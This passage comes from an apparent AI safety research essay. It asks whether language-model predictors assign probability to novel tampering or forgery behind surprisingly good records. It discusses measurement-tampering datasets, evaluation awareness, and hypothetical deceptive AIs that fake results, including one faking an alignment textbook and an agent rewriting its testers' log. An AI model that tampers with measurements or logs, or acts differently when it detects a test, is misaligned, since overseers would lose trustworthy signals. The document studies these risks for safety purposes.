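Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because some of those documents contained short French phrases. A few sentences about a forgery could likewise survive in documents about something else. Stricter filters can remove too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted text, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. A filter like that would delete many of the facts needed to infer the forgery along with descriptions of the forgery itself, and a researcher could no longer tell whether the predictor had failed to make the inference or had nothing to make it from.

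Even a perfect filter leaves related safe data in place, and according to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), that data can still support the task developers wanted to remove.

Deleting text also differs from training a model against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the model to predict such text worse. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one whose data they had only filtered. Two predictors could therefore give forgery equally little probability but need very different amounts of new training evidence to change that. Only the filtered kind is relevant to novel tampering, since training a predictor against forgeries means showing it some.

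### Why the tampering datasets leave the question open

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, built four datasets that deal with tampering itself. Besides the vault programs and the stories about profit targets, they include computer programs that pass all their tests but are wrong, and a text-editing task in which unrelated edits can imitate the intended ones. All four training sets contain examples in which every measurement is good but the result is false. The share of such examples ranges from 2% in the editing task to 13% in the stories.

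The main predictor trains on these examples too. The examples don't have labels showing which results are false, but the predictor's penalty falls when it learns to forecast the good measurements that follow tampering. The researchers wanted to know whether they could then extract from the predictor which good measurements to believe, not whether it would give probability to tampering it had never seen.

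One of their baselines comes closer, because they trained it only on the trusted set, which contains no tampering. They trained it to predict whether all the measurements would be good, then tested it on examples with good measurements, some real and some false. A model that had learned to treat the sensors as accurate would predict bad measurements if the diamond was gone, so it would give the false examples lower scores, while a model that had learned how the sensors work would predict good measurements for both. Roger and colleagues hoped for the first kind, since its scores would reveal the tampering, and expected to get it if the truth was easier to compute than the measurements.

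On the stories, the simple baselines either failed to separate real results from false ones or tended to rank the false ones higher. This is mild evidence against the view that training on data without tampering automatically produces a model that treats all results as real. The evidence is only mild because the stories were tested on a small model, with 1.4 billion parameters, which may have misunderstood them. The stories also reveal the tampering by stating the AI's plan, and the model had already trained on ordinary text, which includes material about fraud.

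### Reports that are surprising and true

A predictor that suspected forgery whenever a record surprised it would do well on forged statements, but it would also doubt records of real breakthroughs. Tests that used only forgeries would miss this error. Gemini 3's dismissal of genuine news from November 2025 shows that the error occurs in practice, but a few conversations with a chatbot can't establish how common it is or what triggers it.

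A better test would need matched pairs. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) describes a way to build part of such a test. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write four versions of a claim, with either the right or the wrong answer, attributed to either a user or a document. Everything else about the claim had to stay the same. One of their examples is about an ordinary subject, revolving doors at a bank, but the same method would work with stranger facts.

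To adapt it, a researcher could collect true reports of events that happened after a model's training data ended and to which the model assigns very low probability. She could pair each with an invented report that has the same style, the same date and an equally low probability. If the model labelled the true reports fake as often as the invented ones, it would be responding to the low probability or the date. If it labelled more of the invented ones fake, it would be using other evidence, such as who would gain from the claim or how hard it would be to fake. She would also have to include reports with old dates, to separate the effect of the date from that of the low probability.

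### The missing experiment

A direct test would combine parts of all these designs. The training data would contain honest records and general text on deception, but no examples or descriptions of one particular trick. The researcher would then condition the predictor on a very good record and measure how much probability it gave to that trick.

She could make the trick absent by inventing the device it attacks, much as Hu and colleagues invented people. Imagine a fictional bank whose sealing machine stamps a statement when it hears a certain chord. The training data would have four parts:

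- Hundreds of thousands of bank statements from invented companies, all honest, along with letters, tax returns and audits from the following year that agree with them.
- Ordinary writing about art forgers, spies and card cheats, with financial fraud filtered out, so that the predictor can't simply learn that fraud stories follow spectacular profits.
- A manual for the sealing machine, which explains how it responds to sound.
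- A catalogue of musical instruments, one of which can play the chord.

No training document would mention playing the chord to get a false seal. It would be best to train the predictor from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a model trained on the internet would already know about the "phone phreaks", who used tones to get free telephone calls. Such a model's training data would lack the trick only for this device.

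The researcher would then show the predictor sealed statements with larger and larger profits and ask it for a later audit, a creditor's letter, a court report and a plain answer to whether the money is in the account. Audits alone wouldn't be enough, because every audit in the training data is clean and the predictor might keep forecasting clean ones for the same reason that GPT-3.5 kept getting short distances wrong. As in the audit test, she would note the method of forgery each time and compare its probability with that of an absurd finding.

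Since she generated the statements, she knows how rare each profit is and can check whether the predictor's odds of forgery rise as the claimed profit gets rarer. By the odds formula, they should be ten times higher for a profit that is ten times rarer among real statements, provided that a forger would be equally likely to claim either amount. A predictor with a trusting model would show no such increase. The experiment with biased coins suggests that this comparison would be more reliable than any single probability.

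She could find out where the probability comes from by training more copies on altered data. If the predictor worked out the trick by combining pieces of its training data, removing the instrument catalogue should make the chord method much less probable, and removing the writing about deception should lower the probability of every kind of forgery. Another copy, trained on a text that describes the trick, would indicate how much probability a predictor gives the trick when it doesn't have to invent it. She could also vary the prompt. A note that the machine stood in a soundproof vault should lower the probability of the chord method, while a note about the machine's color should not.

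A small model might fail this test just because it can't combine the manual with the catalogue, so the researcher should also ask it directly whether the instrument could set off the machine. If it can't answer, a low probability of forgery would be no evidence that it treats its records as reliable. But if it answers correctly and still gives a forged seal no more probability than an absurd finding, however large the profit, then its forecasts leave out information it can give when asked.

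## How greater capability changes the answer

A larger predictor would be more likely to connect the manual for the sealing machine with the catalogue of instruments. It wouldn't necessarily give a forged seal more probability, because it would also have better estimates of the alternatives to forgery. Greater capability includes several abilities, and some of them lower the probability the predictor gives to tampering.

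### What a stronger predictor does better

A stronger predictor can represent more ways to tamper. Suppose a weak one can represent ten ways of faking a bank statement and a strong one can represent those ten and forty more. If the first ten keep their probabilities, the other forty raise the total probability of tampering.

A more capable predictor can also estimate more accurately how likely each method of tampering is. A weak predictor may have learned too little engineering to give a screen in front of a camera more probability than the tiny machines, while a strong one would give the screen far more. Learning more about motives has a similar effect. A founder about to sell her shares has a reason to exaggerate the profit, while one about to pay tax on it has a reason to hide it. A strong predictor would therefore give much more probability to an inflated statement from the first founder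 than from the second.

A better predictor should also be better at recognizing when a user typed the text as a prompt, which lowers the probability it gives to both forgery and real success.

Knowing more about the world can make the good result itself more or less surprising. A strong predictor might notice that the young company owns a patent every phone maker needs, which would make a billion-dollar profit much easier to believe. But Hubinger and colleagues discuss users who want research from a world without powerful AI, and who therefore give the predictor news of a nuclear war that has set the technology back. The users may think such a war fairly likely, while a predictor that knows more about international politics than they do might find it extremely unlikely and attribute the news to a hostile AI instead.

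People also ask stronger predictors for harder things. Hubinger and colleagues think that if a user requests something no human society could produce, the predictor will almost certainly attribute it to an AI. One of their suggestions is to ask for less and use other methods for anything beyond human ability.

### Why the average need not rise

Suppose 100 of 1,000 spectacular bank statements are forgeries. A weak predictor that can't tell them apart gives each a 10% chance of being forged. A strong one gives 70% to 100 of the statements and about 3.3% to the other 900. Both predictors are calibrated if 70 of those 100 statements and 30 of the other 900 really are forged. The average for the strong predictor is still 10%, because the expected number of forgeries has to be the same:

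100 × 0.70 + 900 × 0.033 ≈ 100.

If both predictors are calibrated, the more capable one assigns a higher probability of forgery to some records and a lower probability to others. The average rises only if the weaker predictor's average was too low. That could easily happen with a novel method of forgery, since ignoring the method doesn't increase a predictor's loss on honest training data.

The audit test can also mislead a researcher comparing the two predictors, because the strong one can give forgery more probability but produce fewer reports of it. Suppose both predict a false alarm rate of 1%. The weak predictor gives forgery 10% and predicts that auditors would expose 60% of forgeries, so 6.9% of its continuations report a forgery. The strong predictor gives forgery 30% but correctly predicts that the method would fool most auditors. It puts the exposure rate at only 10%, so 3.7% of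 its continuations report a forgery.

### Three predictors and one bank statement

The next table applies the odds formula to three predictors, using invented inputs. As before, a real profit would produce the billion-dollar statement with probability 0.9, and there are no other explanations.

| Predictor | Prior for tampering | Chance that the forger produces this statement | Prior for a real profit | Probability of tampering |
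|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Middling | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 92% |
| Strong | 2 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 25,000 | 10% |

The weak predictor hardly represents the new method, so it treats the statement as true. The middling predictor models forgers well enough to give forgery significant probability, and it doesn't represent any way the company could have earned the money. The strong predictor gives forgery even more probability, but it also takes the patent into account, so it gives a real profit 400 times the probability that the other two do.

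If there were no patent, and the strong predictor put a real profit at 1 in 10 million as well, it would give tampering a 98% probability. If it also gave a 90% probability that a user had typed the statement as a prompt, the probability of tampering would fall to 1% with the patent and about 10% without it. Knowing only that a predictor is strong therefore tells us little about the probability it will give to tampering with a particular record.

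### Do larger models recognize prompts better?

The closest evidence on recognizing prompts comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used 203 prompts to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates tests from ordinary use, then checked how well that direction sorted 400 other prompts. It sorted them better in larger models, and the researchers concluded that the improvement follows a power law regular enough to forecast for future models.

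In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, with more sizes from the same families, and found no such law. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores for Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Scores for the Qwen 2.5 models reached 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. The earlier paper had excluded Qwen models, partly because of reports that they had seen benchmark data in training, but Manek found no sign that they had memorized this benchmark.

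Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test. The smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right slightly less often than chance, although its internal activity separated the two kinds of prompt better than any other Qwen model's did. A model may therefore hold information about where a prompt came from without using it in its answers.

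Size may also change which clues a model uses. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studied six models with up to about 14 billion parameters and reports that the smaller ones recognized tests by the prompt's format, while the larger ones often relied on reasoning about the prompt. If this extends to documents, copying the layout of a real bank statement could make a weak predictor treat a prompt as genuine, but a stronger one might still take into account whether anyone had a reason to write it. All six models are small by current standards, and telling a test from ordinary use is only loosely similar to telling a real document from one a user typed into the prompt.

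### Following a trend too far

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how well models forecast growth that may suddenly end. In one experiment they simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until the health authorities intervene. The models saw 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers meant, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

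More capable models made worse forecasts. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. For series that grew linearly before a similar crash, it was +0.61. More capable models also made worse forecasts on real data for COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. Each model had to give a value that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The more capable models raised this value to follow the growth, but their low estimates barely moved.

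Suppose the young company's earlier statements show profits that double every few months. A stronger predictor is likely to extrapolate that growth further, so it would assign a higher prior to a real billion-dollar profit and less probability to tampering. If the founder forged the earlier statements as well as the billion-dollar one, the predictor would be using forgeries as evidence that the profit is real.

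But in the measles data, the stronger models were right to give extreme outcomes more probability than weaker models did. The true number of cases 16 weeks ahead exceeded the models' high estimate about four times in five, when it should have done so one time in ten, and the more capable models came closer to the right rate. They also did better on yes-or-no questions about a strategy game, where the correlation between capability and performance was +0.45. Whether somebody forged a statement is also a yes-or-no question, so the results don't show that stronger models will answer it worse.

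#### A possibility recalled and dropped

To check whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Merrill and colleagues also asked four models what had been happening to the economy in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The models correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. But naming the country and period did not remove the pattern in the hyperinflation forecasts, although similar information reversed it for COVID-19.

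In one case, when forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A more capable predictor may be more likely to mention forgery, but these results are a reason to measure separately how much probability it gives to forgery.

#### What further training changes

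Most models that people use have been trained further after learning to predict text, often by reinforcement learning, so their mistakes may not be those of a pure predictor. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains one way this training can distort probabilities. If developers reward a model only for right answers, a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious guess. The model can then become more accurate while its stated confidence becomes less reliable.

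Merrill and colleagues separated size from further training by comparing two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without it. They gave the models 100 simulated epidemics as bare numbers to continue, with no instructions, which is close to what a pure predictor does. These are the median error scores 210 days ahead:

| Model | Prediction training only | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
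| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

The larger model did worse even without further training, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. Further training made the larger model's typical error about 34 times as big. Merrill and colleagues can't say which part of that training was responsible, because Meta combined learning from human feedback with several other kinds of training and hasn't released the intermediate models.

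#### More time to reason

Reasoning in writing before answering should help a model put together a trick from several facts, and it does help with some ordinary forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with low, medium and high reasoning effort. When the model could think and search the web freely, its forecasts were much worse at low effort. Low effort made less difference when a procedure had the model break each question into parts, so some of the benefit of longer reasoning may come from organizing the problem. However, people were already betting on the events in these questions, so somebody had already thought of every one.

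Extra reasoning did little to improve forecasts of growth that later stops. Merrill and colleagues gave three of their strongest models more time to reason about measles outbreaks. GPT-5.1's forecasts improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks ahead, but at 16 and 20 weeks all three models' errors hardly changed. Neither experiment tested whether longer reasoning leads a model to give more probability to a cause it has never read about.

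### Conceiving of a deceiver without matching it

Hubinger and colleagues claim that a predictor need only conceive of a hostile superhuman AI, not match it. We can use the odds formula to check this claim one input at a time.

In one respect, a superhuman deceiver is easier to model than a human one. To estimate whether an ordinary forger could fool a bank's scanner, a predictor needs information about scanners. A predictor that treats the deceiver as able to fake anything only has to estimate whether the deceiver would want to fake this particular record, which a weak predictor can do roughly.

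Giving a hypothesis a substantial prior is harder than conceiving of it. Claude's forecast of Brazilian prices shows that a model can describe an alternative and still give it almost no influence. A predictor that can conceive of the AI will therefore give it some credence, but not necessarily enough to matter.

A predictor's ability also limits what it can write once it has adopted the explanation. Hubinger and colleagues accept that it wouldn't reproduce a superintelligence's output exactly, but they argue that its best guess could still be dangerous. A weak predictor might write a fake alignment textbook with errors that an expert would spot in minutes, while a strong one might write a textbook persuasive enough for people to act on. The harm from such a prediction can therefore grow with capability even if its probability stays the same.

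#### Predictors that stop before the computer

A modern predictor has been trained on many stories about superhuman AI, so it can easily represent one. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model that lacked the concept of a modern computer because it was trained only on nineteenth-century writing. When given the word "computer", it connected the word with calculation, then with statistics, and ended up describing a "hypertrophied lung". The paper defends this answer as an inference constrained by what a nineteenth-century source could know. A predictor like this could give probability to a clerk altering a ledger, but it would have great difficulty giving any to somebody altering the bank's software.

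Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They measured the model's surprisal, which is higher for text the model gives less probability, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for several historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and the rise began shortly before the models' cutoff dates. In both cases, high surprisal may reflect the event itself or just the modern words in its description. These measurements also don't show whether larger models have lower surprisal.

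Levine and colleagues measured the effect of size on writing Python programs, another task absent from the old-text models' training data. They trained old-text and modern models with increasing amounts of computing power, showed them a few example programs and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models improved slowly with scale but stayed far behind the modern ones, solving only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. One old-text model, shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

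This suggests that a predictor can go somewhat beyond its training data when the new thing is a small variation on something in its input. A screen that fools a camera may be that close to what a modern predictor has learned. Predicting a trick that depends on an unfamiliar technology is more like writing a whole program, where scale has so far brought small gains.

### When the world being predicted changes

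The best explanation of a record can also change because the world has changed. In the chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, the likely player of a very strong game was a person in 1990 and a computer in 2022. Suppose one human game in 10,000 reaches a certain strength. If computers play half of all recorded games and always reach that strength, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that a game that strong came from a computer. A predictor trained only on records from 1990 would still attribute the game to a person, however well it understood chess.

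The reasoning about computer chess also applies to forgery. As tools for forging images and documents improve, a convincing image or document becomes weaker evidence that what it shows is real. Hubinger and colleagues expect that any given page of the internet will become more likely to come from an AI system as these systems write more of it, and that this will become true of the best pages in particular as the systems write better.

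They add that a predictor looking further ahead will suspect a deceptive AI behind less improbable requests, since powerful AIs are more likely to exist later. But honest success may become more likely too. Suppose a predictor is asked for a solution to the alignment problem dated tomorrow. It assigns a probability of 1 in a million that there is a hostile AI that would certainly fake one, and 1 in 100,000 that people have found one. Given that a solution appears, the probability that the AI faked it is about 9%. For a solution dated ten years ahead, the first two probabilities might be 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which again gives about 9%. If people's chance of having found one by then were only 1 in 100, the probability of a fake would be 50%.

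The forecast therefore depends on whether safety research keeps pace with AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting such a future is safe only if hostile AIs were already unlikely, so the method is least useful where people need it most. As a remedy, they consider training on data from the past and asking only about the past, when a powerful AI was less likely to exist. This would exclude a lot of useful data, and it can be hard to keep later information out of old data. Levine and colleagues filtered out text from after 1930, but their model still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

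#### Reports of tampering in later training data

Later datasets will also contain more accounts of tampering by AI systems. Suppose newspapers report that an AI agent rewrote the log its testers were reading. As with the tiny machines, a predictor trained on data that includes the story can recall the method instead of having to work it out. Whether a method is "never represented in the training data" therefore depends on the dataset and when its collection stopped.

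The same story helps less with predicting methods that nobody has reported, though it may still raise their total probability. For the file of 1,000 exposed forgeries, with 40 methods seen once, the Good-Turing estimate was 4%. If the next 50 cases include ten more methods seen once, and none of the original 40 recurs, the estimate rises to about 4.8%. But newspapers can report only tampering that somebody discovered, so these stories may mostly teach a predictor to expect clumsy tampering.

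New reports of tampering also make it harder to compare old and new models. If a 2026 model gives a higher probability than a 2023 model that a test log was forged, the newer model may be better at reasoning, or its training data may just include a similar case.

One way to separate the two is to train models of several sizes on the same old text and test them on frauds invented later. For example, a researcher could give each model a description of a magnetic-stripe bank card, followed by a log in which one card is used to withdraw cash in two distant cities within a minute. She could then count how many continuations mention a copied card. Models trained on old text can so far write only one-line programs, so she would also have to check that they understood what the card does.
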